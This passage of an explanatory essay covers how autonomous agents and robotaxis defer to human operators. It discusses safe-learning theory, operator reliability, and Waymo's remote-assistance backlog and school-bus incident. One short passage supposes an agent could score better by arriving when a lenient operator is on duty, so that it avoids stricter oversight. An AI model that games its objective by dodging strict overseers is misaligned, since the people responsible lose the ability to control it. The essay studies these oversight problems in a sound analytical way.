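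The researchers simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays who tired over the working week. The system's chance of ranking a randomly chosen image with a given condition above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert's accuracy as changing with accumulated workload, and includes a test in which accuracy falls from above 90 per cent to below 50 per cent within 80 cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers several experts whose accuracy and availability change over time.

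A system that stops deferring to a tired expert will not detect when that expert recovers, because it can check only the answers it requests. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to test whether the expert has recovered. The overtaking car had a similar problem, but it stopped receiving signals because it relied on the human too much.

These methods are difficult to apply to a competence-aware system because they need a correct answer to compare with the expert's. A later scan might show whether a radiologist was right, but when an operator refuses to let a robot through a door, there is usually no way to find out whether the robot would have managed. If refusals become more common, the robot can detect that the operator has changed, but not whether their judgement has got better or worse.

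### Adopting an operator's mistaken limits

Making the agent better at predicting its operator does not correct the operator. Weather has no effect on the simulated car's driving, yet the operator "Cautious" takes over whenever the car tries to overtake in snow. After refinement adds the weather, the car hands over in snow and counts as level-optimal. If 200 of its 1,000 overtaking manoeuvres are in snow and each handover has a cost of 10, the operator's caution adds an unnecessary 2,000 to the human cost, which even a perfect level-optimality score would not show.

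Basich and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a competence-aware system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Deferring to the operator makes sense when the operator knows of hazards that the sensors miss. But "Cautious" intervenes partly because bad weather makes it harder for a human to assess the road, which is as much a limit of the supervisor as of the car.

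The operator's habits can also make driving less safe. Basich and colleagues describe a driver who feels pressure from the vehicle behind and overrides the car while it is sensibly waiting for oncoming traffic. A system that models this driver accurately will learn to predict a takeover there, and may hand over control before it starts to wait. In the simulation this does no harm, because the human always completes the manoeuvre successfully.

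With several operators, an accurate model could even help the agent avoid the stricter ones. If one operator allows driving in snow and another refuses, a contextual system could do better on its objective by arriving when the lenient operator is on duty. The objective doesn't distinguish an operator who is lenient because they understand the car from one who is careless.

Designers could look for such problems by comparing the agent's two sets of predictions. If the domain model predicts that overtaking works equally well in snow, but the feedback profile predicts that the operator will override it, the operator either knows something that isn't in the model or is too cautious. The agent can't tell which, but it can report the disagreement to someone who can investigate.

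Other frameworks keep permission and ability separate from the start. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, so a capable agent may still have to consult its user regularly. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent should gain autonomy in a skill only when there is evidence that it performs the skill well and a human's authorisation is on record. If its performance declines, the system automatically withdraws that autonomy. This would stop a careless operator from granting autonomy to an agent that keeps failing. An overcautious operator could still refuse authorisation, but a record of good performance would give others a reason to question the refusal. The agent can build that record only if someone lets it try. If "Cautious" takes over every time it snows, the evidence would have to come from a test track, a reliable simulator or another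 operator.

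## How many questions does safety require?

A car on a test track can try a manoeuvre, fail and try again, but on a public road one failure may kill somebody, and good driving afterwards doesn't make up for it. Most learning theory doesn't account for this difference. Theorists usually measure a learner by its *regret*, the gap between its total reward and that of a reference policy, and call it successful if its average regret per step falls towards zero. A learner can meet this standard despite many serious mistakes, as long as it can recover from them.

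*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. An agent that learns only by trying has to guess, but if it can ask an operator, it can learn which action is right without taking the wrong one.

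Researchers in this field call the operator a "mentor", who chooses the action instead of approving or refusing a proposal. Their theorems also bound the harm an agent does while learning, whereas the convergence theorem for competence-aware systems describes only the end result of learning.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each one, the agent either acts on its own or asks a human operator and takes the operator's action. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe (any irreparable harm) at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs, because in real life one learns whether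 a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret in this model is the operator's probability of getting through every step safely minus the agent's. Suppose the operator is perfectly safe and the agent has a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps. The agent's average shortfall is only 0.001 per step, but its chance of getting through all 1,000 safely is 37 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks a question to approach zero, because an agent that always asked would have no regret but would never act on its own.

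The agent needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that what the operator does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If *m*(*x*) is the operator's action in situation *x* and μ is the payoff, then

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

The constant *L* sets how quickly the risk can grow with distance.

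### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation and a perfectly safe operator, for any agent that asks questions on a share of time steps that tends to zero, there is a case in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as *T* grows.

The proof divides a scale from 0 to 1 into sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, so the risk doesn't change faster than local generalisation allows.

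Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. At least 9,000 sections receive no answer, so the agent has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each error would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61 per cent chance of getting through. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps.

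### When the share of questions can fall to zero

An operator with 10,000 unrelated rules is hard to learn from. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the operator's policy belongs to a known set of policies that isn't too complex.

One measure of a policy set's complexity is its *VC dimension*. For a choice between two actions, this is the size of the largest group of situations for which each possible combination of answers is matched by some policy in the set. Suppose a delivery robot meets ramps of varying steepness, and its operator drives down the gentle ones and takes a detour around the rest. The set of policies with a single steepness cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. For any one ramp, the set has a policy for each answer, but it has no policy that takes a detour around a gentle ramp and drives down a steeper one.

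The regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks both tend to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few cases. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. The first result still requires local generalisation. Without it, a single error could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks will almost certainly make such an error.

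The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that don't match the operator's answers. At each step, it randomly draws a policy according to these weights and uses it to select an action. The agent takes that action only if the operator chose the same one before in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the operator. It also asks occasionally at random to keep the weights up to date.

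Suppose the operator has driven down a ramp of steepness 0.20 and taken a detour around one of 0.70, and the robot's distance limit is 0.05. The robot then reaches a ramp of 0.23. If the proposal is to drive, the nearest ramp the operator drove down is 0.03 away, so the robot goes ahead. If the proposal is to detour, the nearest ramp the operator detoured around is 0.47 away, so the robot asks. At a ramp of 0.45, it asks about either proposal because both earlier ramps are 0.25 away.

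The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance limit keeps the risk added by each mistake below *L* times that limit. With *L* at 1, a mistake adds at most 5 percentage points of risk. A smaller limit would reduce the risk from each mistake but lead to more questions.

Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, with explicit bounds, for situations on a single scale. It divides the scale into narrow intervals, asks once in each interval it encounters and reuses the answer there. Once enough situations have fallen in an interval, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again if it encounters a half where it hasn't yet asked. The table shows one version of their bounds for the ramps, with *L* at 1 and an operator who has one cut-off.

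| Planned number of ramps | Most questions | Share of ramps | Most added risk over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 158,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

The designers set the interval width based on the planned length of the run. The risk in the last column therefore falls because they make the robot more cautious for longer runs, not because a given robot's accumulated risk shrinks as it keeps running.

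These are worst-case limits for an algorithm that doesn't know how many cut-offs the operator has. If the robot knew there was only one cut-off, it would need to ask only about ramps steeper than any the operator had driven down and gentler than any they had avoided. If the ramps' steepness were random, the robot would then need about 20 questions to handle 10,000 ramps without a mistake. Knowing the form of the operator's rule can save far more questions than improving the distance limit.

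### Earning reward when errors are permanent

A delivery robot that takes every detour may never fall off a ramp, but it will deliver few parcels. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. In this setting, actions can permanently change the agent's later situation, nobody resets it, and there can be infinitely many possible states.

They measure regret by running the operator and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier work instead compared them in the states the agent had reached. By that measure, an agent that has chosen the path to permanent low reward adds no further regret, because all actions there are equally good. With separate runs, its regret is close to the maximum.

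Plaut and colleagues use the same kind of algorithm as before and prove that the lost reward is at most *T* + 1 times the total regret of an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe. One mistake could ruin all the remaining steps, but if the total probability of a mistake shrinks as *T* grows, the average loss per step still tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible errors. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

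However, the number of questions depends heavily on how many dimensions the agent needs to describe its situation. With *n* dimensions, the bound grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table omits the constants in the bound, which could make the figures larger.

| Dimensions | Share of questions after a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
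| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot that made one decision per second would take about three years to reach 10⁸ steps, but no machine could reach 10⁴⁴. The bound grows this quickly because the agent starts with no knowledge and may have to ask questions throughout the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. These figures are upper limits, so some agents may need fewer.

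### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent has a large collection of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it makes observations. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β, and chooses the plan whose worst-case result across those models is best.

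Suppose a robot can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. It has four models, with probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent, and β is 0.95, so it considers the first three. Crossing has a value of 0.9 in the first two models but 0.1 in the third, where the ice is thin. Walking around has a value of 0.5 in all three. The pessimistic robot walks around because the worst-case value is 0.5 for walking around and 0.1 for crossing. With β at 0.6, it would consider only the most probable model and cross the ice.

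To decide whether to hand over to the operator, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the operator, according to their probabilities, and uses them to predict the value the operator would achieve. It hands over if this predicted value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the predicted value is 0.8 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot at the pond hands over 15 per cent of the time. The agent also hands over whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

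Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the operator's would be from the same position. They also prove that the probability of the agent handing control to the operator tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the operator. In one example, the operator chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

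The safety guarantee is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause a given event unless it has happened before, even if its designers never thought of that event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can refute this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account.

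β may have to be extremely high. If the agent initially gives the imagined model a probability of 0.001, a β of 0.99999 guarantees at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the event, but with a β of 0.999 the bound guarantees nothing. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. And if the operator causes the event once, the guarantee no longer covers it. An operator who crosses thin ice and survives has set a precedent.

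Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent needs to match the operator or how many times it will hand over control before then. The calculations are intractable except with very simple collections of models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent with several mentors. The agent's average regret relative to the best mentor tends to zero, and its optimising policy does not trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor has done so. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

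### Yielding control in unfamiliar environments

Practical agents have to use much cruder rules for deciding when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 such rules in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation tasks. A "novice" program that had mastered one set of tasks faced a different set, such as larger mazes or harder game levels. It could get help from a second program that was expert in the new tasks. The rule determined which program acted at each step, so control could return to the novice after the expert had acted.

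Each rule had to be tuned without the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore imitated the test conditions by training a deliberately weak novice and letting the original novice act as the expert on the familiar tasks. They scored every rule by the reward it earned minus a penalty for each step under expert control, averaged over a range of penalties.

No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. One of the most successful methods called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the imitation test. Rules based on the novice's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed a dedicated novelty detector in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues also trained a near-optimal rule with access to the expert and the new tasks. Most methods performed much worse than this rule, particularly in the video games and manipulation tasks.

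Choosing each rule's settings using the real test conditions improved performance little in most environments, so tuning was not the main problem. Replacing the candidate rules with ones learned by the near-optimal method produced substantial gains in ten environments. A threshold on a single score seems too simple for deciding who should act.

The success of random calls doesn't show that they are safe. The score measures average performance, and the experts were programs whose use carried a fixed penalty per step. A robot that asked for help at random 30 per cent of the time would still have no help in 70 per cent of dangerous moments.

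### Which assumptions fail first

The assumption about similarity is probably the first to fail, because an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help, however good the operator is. A car that represents an ambulance as ordinary traffic will find many earlier examples at a distance of zero, and its error may be far more dangerous than the distance limit implies.

Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent only needs to measure how far a situation is from the nearest one it has already asked about, in a description where similar situations have similar risks. It doesn't need the complete description. For example, if the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots above 3 millimetres on an X-ray, a suitable measure would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. But the agent would have to know about the jump before it asked. They call their algorithm "not ready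 for practical usage" and acknowledge that it effectively needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

The theorems also assume that the situation does not change while the agent waits for the operator's answer, though even a short delay can matter when a car is in the oncoming lane. The agent must also ask before the harm occurs. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to avoid states they could not get out of on their own and to request help if they entered one. This works when a robot arm pushes an object off a table, because a person can put it back, but after a crash the request would come too late.

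If no operator is available, an agent can sometimes choose not to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that choose between abstaining, which is safe, and taking an action that could cause unlimited loss. These agents can learn when to act if some situations are close enough to what they know, but if every situation is far from it, they have no safe way to find out where acting would help.

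The operator must also be safe, because an agent that closely matches a reckless operator still has low regret. Cohen and Hutter point out that an operator who would never cause a disaster might still fail to recognise the steps by which a machine could cause one. In competence-aware systems, operators judge the machine's actions instead of choosing them, so the guarantees for mentors don't carry over directly to approvals and overrides.

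Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result depends much less on favourable conditions. It holds even when the operator is perfect and answers immediately, and even if the agent knows every future situation in advance. A designer who promises that an agent will need less and less supervision therefore needs a reason to believe that the operator's choices follow a pattern the agent can learn.

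## What does asking cost?

The theorems on safe learning limit how many questions an agent asks, but they count every question equally. In practice, one question may take 30 seconds of someone's time, while another may leave a car blocking an ambulance. Designers of competence-aware systems usually set the penalty for a question in advance, although an operator's workload can change within minutes.

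Suppose the delivery robot at the closed door calls a caretaker. The caretaker spends 30 seconds reading the request and replying. If they were repairing a boiler, they may also need several minutes to find their place again. Waiting for the reply makes the parcel late and leaves the robot standing in a corridor where people may trip over it.

Reducing one of these burdens often increases another. Full-time operators have no other work to interrupt, but their employer pays them even when no requests arrive. A passer-by costs nothing to employ, but the robot may have to wait ten minutes for one.

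### Interrupting people in an office

The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University could find their way around a building, but they had no arms, so they needed a person to press the lift buttons. A robot could wait by the lift for somebody who was going to use it anyway, or go to an office and ask somebody to walk back with it.

In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people in a web survey where a robot should look for help. Many of the 100 questions included a map showing the robot, the lift or kitchen, and the people who might help. When somebody might already be at the place where the robot needed help, participants wanted it to look there first in 60 per cent of answers about the lift and 80 per cent of those about making coffee. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17 per cent said they would come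 from anywhere in the building.

People's willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked them and how often it had asked that week. They were less willing to help again soon if their help turned out to be unnecessary. Sixty-nine per cent would help again within eight hours if nobody else was at the lift, compared with 47 per cent if somebody else had turned up.

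Rosenthal and Veloso used these answers to estimate the cost of asking at each office. Their formula combines the robot's journey, the chance that the person is in, the cost of disturbing them, the chance that they agree, the walk back, and the risk that they aren't needed or don't know how to help. If nobody helps, the robot incurs a fixed penalty for having to look elsewhere.

The following invented example leaves out the last two risks and sets the penalty at 10. Both people are in their offices 90 per cent of the time.

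| | Near office, asked yesterday | Far office, not asked for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's journey | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of disturbing the person | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that the person agrees | 30% | 80% |
| Walk back to the lift | 1 | 2 |
| Expected cost | 11.3 | 7.1 |

The robot should go to the far office because the person nearby will probably refuse and will resent the question more. A robot that considered only distance would keep asking the nearest person until they stopped helping.

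The robot also has to decide how long to wait for help at the lift before looking for someone in an office. Rosenthal and Veloso first assumed that people arrive at random at a steady rate, but under that model the robot never left. They then used the solution to the ski rental problem, in which a skier must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how long the season will last. The skier should rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price, then buy. Similarly, if finding help in an office takes three minutes, the robot should wait at the lift for three minutes before it leaves. At worst it takes six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone straight to the office.

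In a simulation with 28 offices, waiting only at the lift averaged five minutes on one floor and ten on another. Going straight to an office almost always took less than three minutes but interrupted somebody every time. The combined method took longer than that but less time than waiting only at the lift, and it visited half as many offices as going straight to them on the busier floor and 20 per cent fewer on the quieter one.

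Early trials in a real building can understate how long a robot will wait for help. A CoBot that only waited at the lift completed 66 tasks on several floors and found help after an average of one minute, far sooner than the simulation suggested, because people were following it out of curiosity. The novelty had worn off by the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the combined method, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it left the lift to look for help. They compare this favourably with waits of five to ten minutes, but the 190 seconds do not include the trip to an office.

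### Whether anybody will answer

A robot that is lost can ask somebody where it is, but the person may be out, busy or wrong. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, described each person with three numbers: the chance that they respond, the chance that a response is correct, and the cost of asking them. If somebody responds 70 per cent of the time and half of those responses are correct, the robot gets a correct answer to 35 per cent of its questions. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same person will give the same answer, so this robot falls back on the best action it can take without help.

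In a small simulated problem used to test the model, a robot heads for one of two offices, but a quarter of the time it ends up at the other without knowing it. It must choose between two moves. The right move for that office earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. A person who answers tells the robot where it is, at a cost of 1 point. In one test, the person in office A answered 70 per cent of the time and the person in office B answered 40 per cent of the time, and their answers were always correct.

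Without asking, the robot scores 5 points on average, whichever office it heads for. If it asks, it averages about 6.4 points when it heads for A and 8.0 when it heads for B, even though it is less likely to get an answer at B. When nobody answers, the robot's best option is to assume it has reached the office it was heading for. It therefore needs an answer mainly when it has reached the wrong office, and a robot that misses B ends up at A, where somebody usually answers.

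The robot did not know how often people answered, so it estimated this from experience. After 5,000 simulated runs, its estimates were 67 and 41 per cent, close to the true figures. A real robot making ten trips a day would need well over a year to complete as many runs. The estimates may also never become exact. When the robot gets no answer and doesn't know which office it is in, it has to count the missing answer partly against both people, so a colleague's absence may lower its estimate for someone who always answers.

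This model assigns no cost to a question that nobody answers, on the assumption that it bothered nobody. That seems optimistic, because somebody may look up, lose their train of thought and decide to ignore the robot, which has still spent time waiting. Rosenthal and colleagues described an earlier CoBot that accompanied visitors to meetings and did account for delay. It had separate costs for questioning a visitor and for making them late, and it could act under greater uncertainty in order to ask less.

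### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless-car companies employ people to answer requests for help from their cars, so the cars don't depend on willing passers-by. In this service, called *remote assistance*, the operator gives information or advice, but the car still does the driving.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes also asked a remote operator to confirm that this was the safest choice, a precaution the company had introduced when its service was new.

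According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to worsen the congestion. City officials were asking residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

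A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the cars on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo had about twice that many cars in all its cities two months later, so the figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car manually, and first responders moved at least two themselves.

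At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline for first responders. The people trying to clear the road therefore had to wait for Waymo, as the cars did. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour.

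In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its account, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected the operators' advice as unsafe. He also suspected that the industry was poor at sorting and assigning requests when they outnumbered the people available. Waymo's account supports a backlog, but the company did not say how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from poor organisation.

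The cars in San Francisco already had a suitable plan for dark traffic signals. They used verified autonomy for a question whose answer was probably almost always "yes", on a day when asking was far more burdensome than usual.

Waymo responded with an update to its whole fleet that gives each car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, the company added a missing feature to the cars' model and raised their level of autonomy where that feature was present. The update should prevent many of the same requests in the next blackout. Waymo has not published evidence on whether cars that ask less often cross dark junctions as safely.

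### Staffing, delays and undisclosed figures

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a rare public staffing figure. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If every request took 30 seconds, an invented figure, 70 agents could answer three or four requests per ride.

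However, not every agent can handle every request. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter sent the same day that it certifies each agent for particular kinds of request. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and police. When many cars send the same kind of request, fewer than 70 people may be able to answer it.

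Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), includes these network delays, in milliseconds. A dash means that the report has no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | – |
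| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The senator's staff treat these delays as a safety risk and cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where the car continues to steer and brake. Waymo says advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, including the human agent's thinking time, so a network delay of a quarter of a second adds little. Waiting for a human agent to become free can take minutes, and the companies gave no figures for these waits on their worst days.

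All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but the company could separately report the requests its cars did not resolve, which determine how many agents it needs. At the hearing in San Francisco, Waymo also declined to disclose how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of operators to cars, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

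Motional came closest to giving a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. This suggests that its cars have improved at passing obstacles, but the total number of requests may not have fallen, because requests of other kinds may have increased.

An older discrepancy illustrates the problem. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator claimed to have intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different events, and nobody has publicly reconciled them. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers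 for autonomous vehicles*.

### How a backlog grows

Because the companies do not publish request rates, the calculations below use invented ones. Suppose 70 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes.

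| Requests per minute | Added to the backlog each minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0 | Few or none | A few seconds at most |
| 150 | 10 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 200 | 60 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 300 | 160 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

Once the operators are at full capacity, a modest rise in requests causes a large rise in waiting. Doubling the rate from 150 to 300 a minute makes the wait 16 times as long. The backlog also remains after requests slow down. If the rate drops from 200 to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the operators reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

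Stopped cars can make the backlog grow even faster by blocking other cars. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Suppose every ten waiting cars cause one extra request each minute from a car stuck behind them. With 200 original requests a minute, about 960 cars would be waiting after ten minutes instead of 600.

A company that plans for ordinary days can easily underestimate how many requests for help will arrive at once. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once every half an hour on average, at unrelated moments. The operators receive about 100 requests a minute, and random variation will push that above 140 in fewer than one minute in a thousand. Staffing for 140 would then almost always be enough, but unknown situations often reach many cars at the same time. A blackout, a flood or a new kind of road sign affects every car in the area, and because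 the cars run the same software, they are likely to need help with the same things.

During a surge, a question adds far more waiting time than the 30 seconds an operator spends on it. In the example with a ten-minute surge, about 3,500 requests arrive before the operators catch up. An unnecessary question in the first minute delays nearly all of them by 0.43 seconds, which adds up to about 25 minutes of waiting. An agent that assigns the same penalty to every question will ask too often during surges. A contextual competence-aware system could avoid this if its designers included the queue length in its input.

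### Reducing the backlog

Employing more operators would help in a surge but leave many idle the rest of the time. With the same invented rates, 300 requests a minute would require 150 people, two-thirds of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day with 100 requests a minute. Waymo sets its staffing from projected journeys and its records of requests by city and time of day. These are useful for predicting demand on a Friday evening, but they are a poor guide to demand during a blackout. Waymo can also move work between its four centres, which protects it if one fails but adds no capacity when all of them are busy.

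Companies can instead reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its operators are and will take cars out of service, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Taking cars out of service stops new trips from adding to the operators' workload, but any car already at a dark junction still has to return to its depot.

Operators can also answer the most urgent requests first. Hoque and colleagues, who developed ThriftyDAgger, later proposed Fleet-DAgger, which gives every robot in a fleet a priority score and assigns the few available humans to the robots with the highest scores. Waymo told the hearing that it had created its own triage system.

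Ranking does not clear the backlog faster. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests each minute are urgent and operators always take those first. The urgent cars hardly wait, but an ordinary request made after ten minutes waits 5 minutes instead of 4.3. The longer wait is worthwhile if the urgent cars are the ones blocking an ambulance. However, a car's uncertainty about its next move does not show who is stuck behind it, so the ranking also needs information from the street and the emergency services. Smith adds that operators may have to free cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each car's request separately.

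A fleet could avoid many of the questions by sharing answers. If half of the 200 requests are about the same power cut, one reply could answer them all and reduce the rate to 100 a minute, which the operators can handle. Waymo's software update works similarly, although the company sent it after the event. Motional uses paths its operators have reviewed as training data, so a review for one car can improve how the others drive.

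An operator can share the fact that the power is out, but not a judgement about whether a police officer is waving traffic through a particular junction. Sharing an answer also spreads any mistake in it. Suppose operators are wrong 1 per cent of the time and all 7,000 crossings need an answer. Separate answers would produce about 70 mistakes, scattered around the city. A single shared answer would probably produce none, but would have a 1 per cent chance of producing 7,000. Hurried operators may also make more mistakes, and a Waymo car has already passed a school bus illegally in Austin after receiving a wrong answer.

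### What the car does while it waits

A slow answer does much less harm if the car can wait somewhere safe. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Several other companies described similar plans for a lost connection. The senator's staff object that this assumes the car can find a safe place without the advice it asked for.

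Motional's cars come to a controlled stop and ask for help, usually when they are already stationary or moving very slowly. If remote help fails, they remain stopped and the company may send somebody. This is a reasonable plan for one car in a hotel's drop-off area. In San Francisco, stopping may have protected each car's passengers, but it blocked the road for other people.

Smith argues that stopping should count as a safe fallback only if it meets a minimum standard. A car is level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation if it can reach a safe condition without human help. Smith would accept that label for a car that keeps moving safely or parks while it waits. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably rank as level 3, which relies on a human as the fallback.

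Some companies have given operators a way to move a stranded car. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take direct control once a car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla says this avoids waiting for a first responder or its field staff. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Moving a car this way probably takes an operator much longer than confirming a plan, so in a blackout these rescues would leave operators less time for the backlog of requests.

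## How reliable are operators' answers?

Clearing a backlog gets answers to the cars sooner, but some of those answers will be wrong. Designers need to know how often operators make mistakes and why, and how much weight a machine should give a reply that contradicts its sensor data.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait, were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

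After three vehicles had passed a school bus, a Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote-assistance agent in Novi, Michigan. Another vehicle went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The day was clear and dry, so bad weather does not explain the mistake. The NTSB has not reported which images the agent received, how long the agent looked at them, or the car's confidence level that the signals were active. It has not determined a probable cause either, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly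 passing school buses*, so a final report may not appear before 2027.

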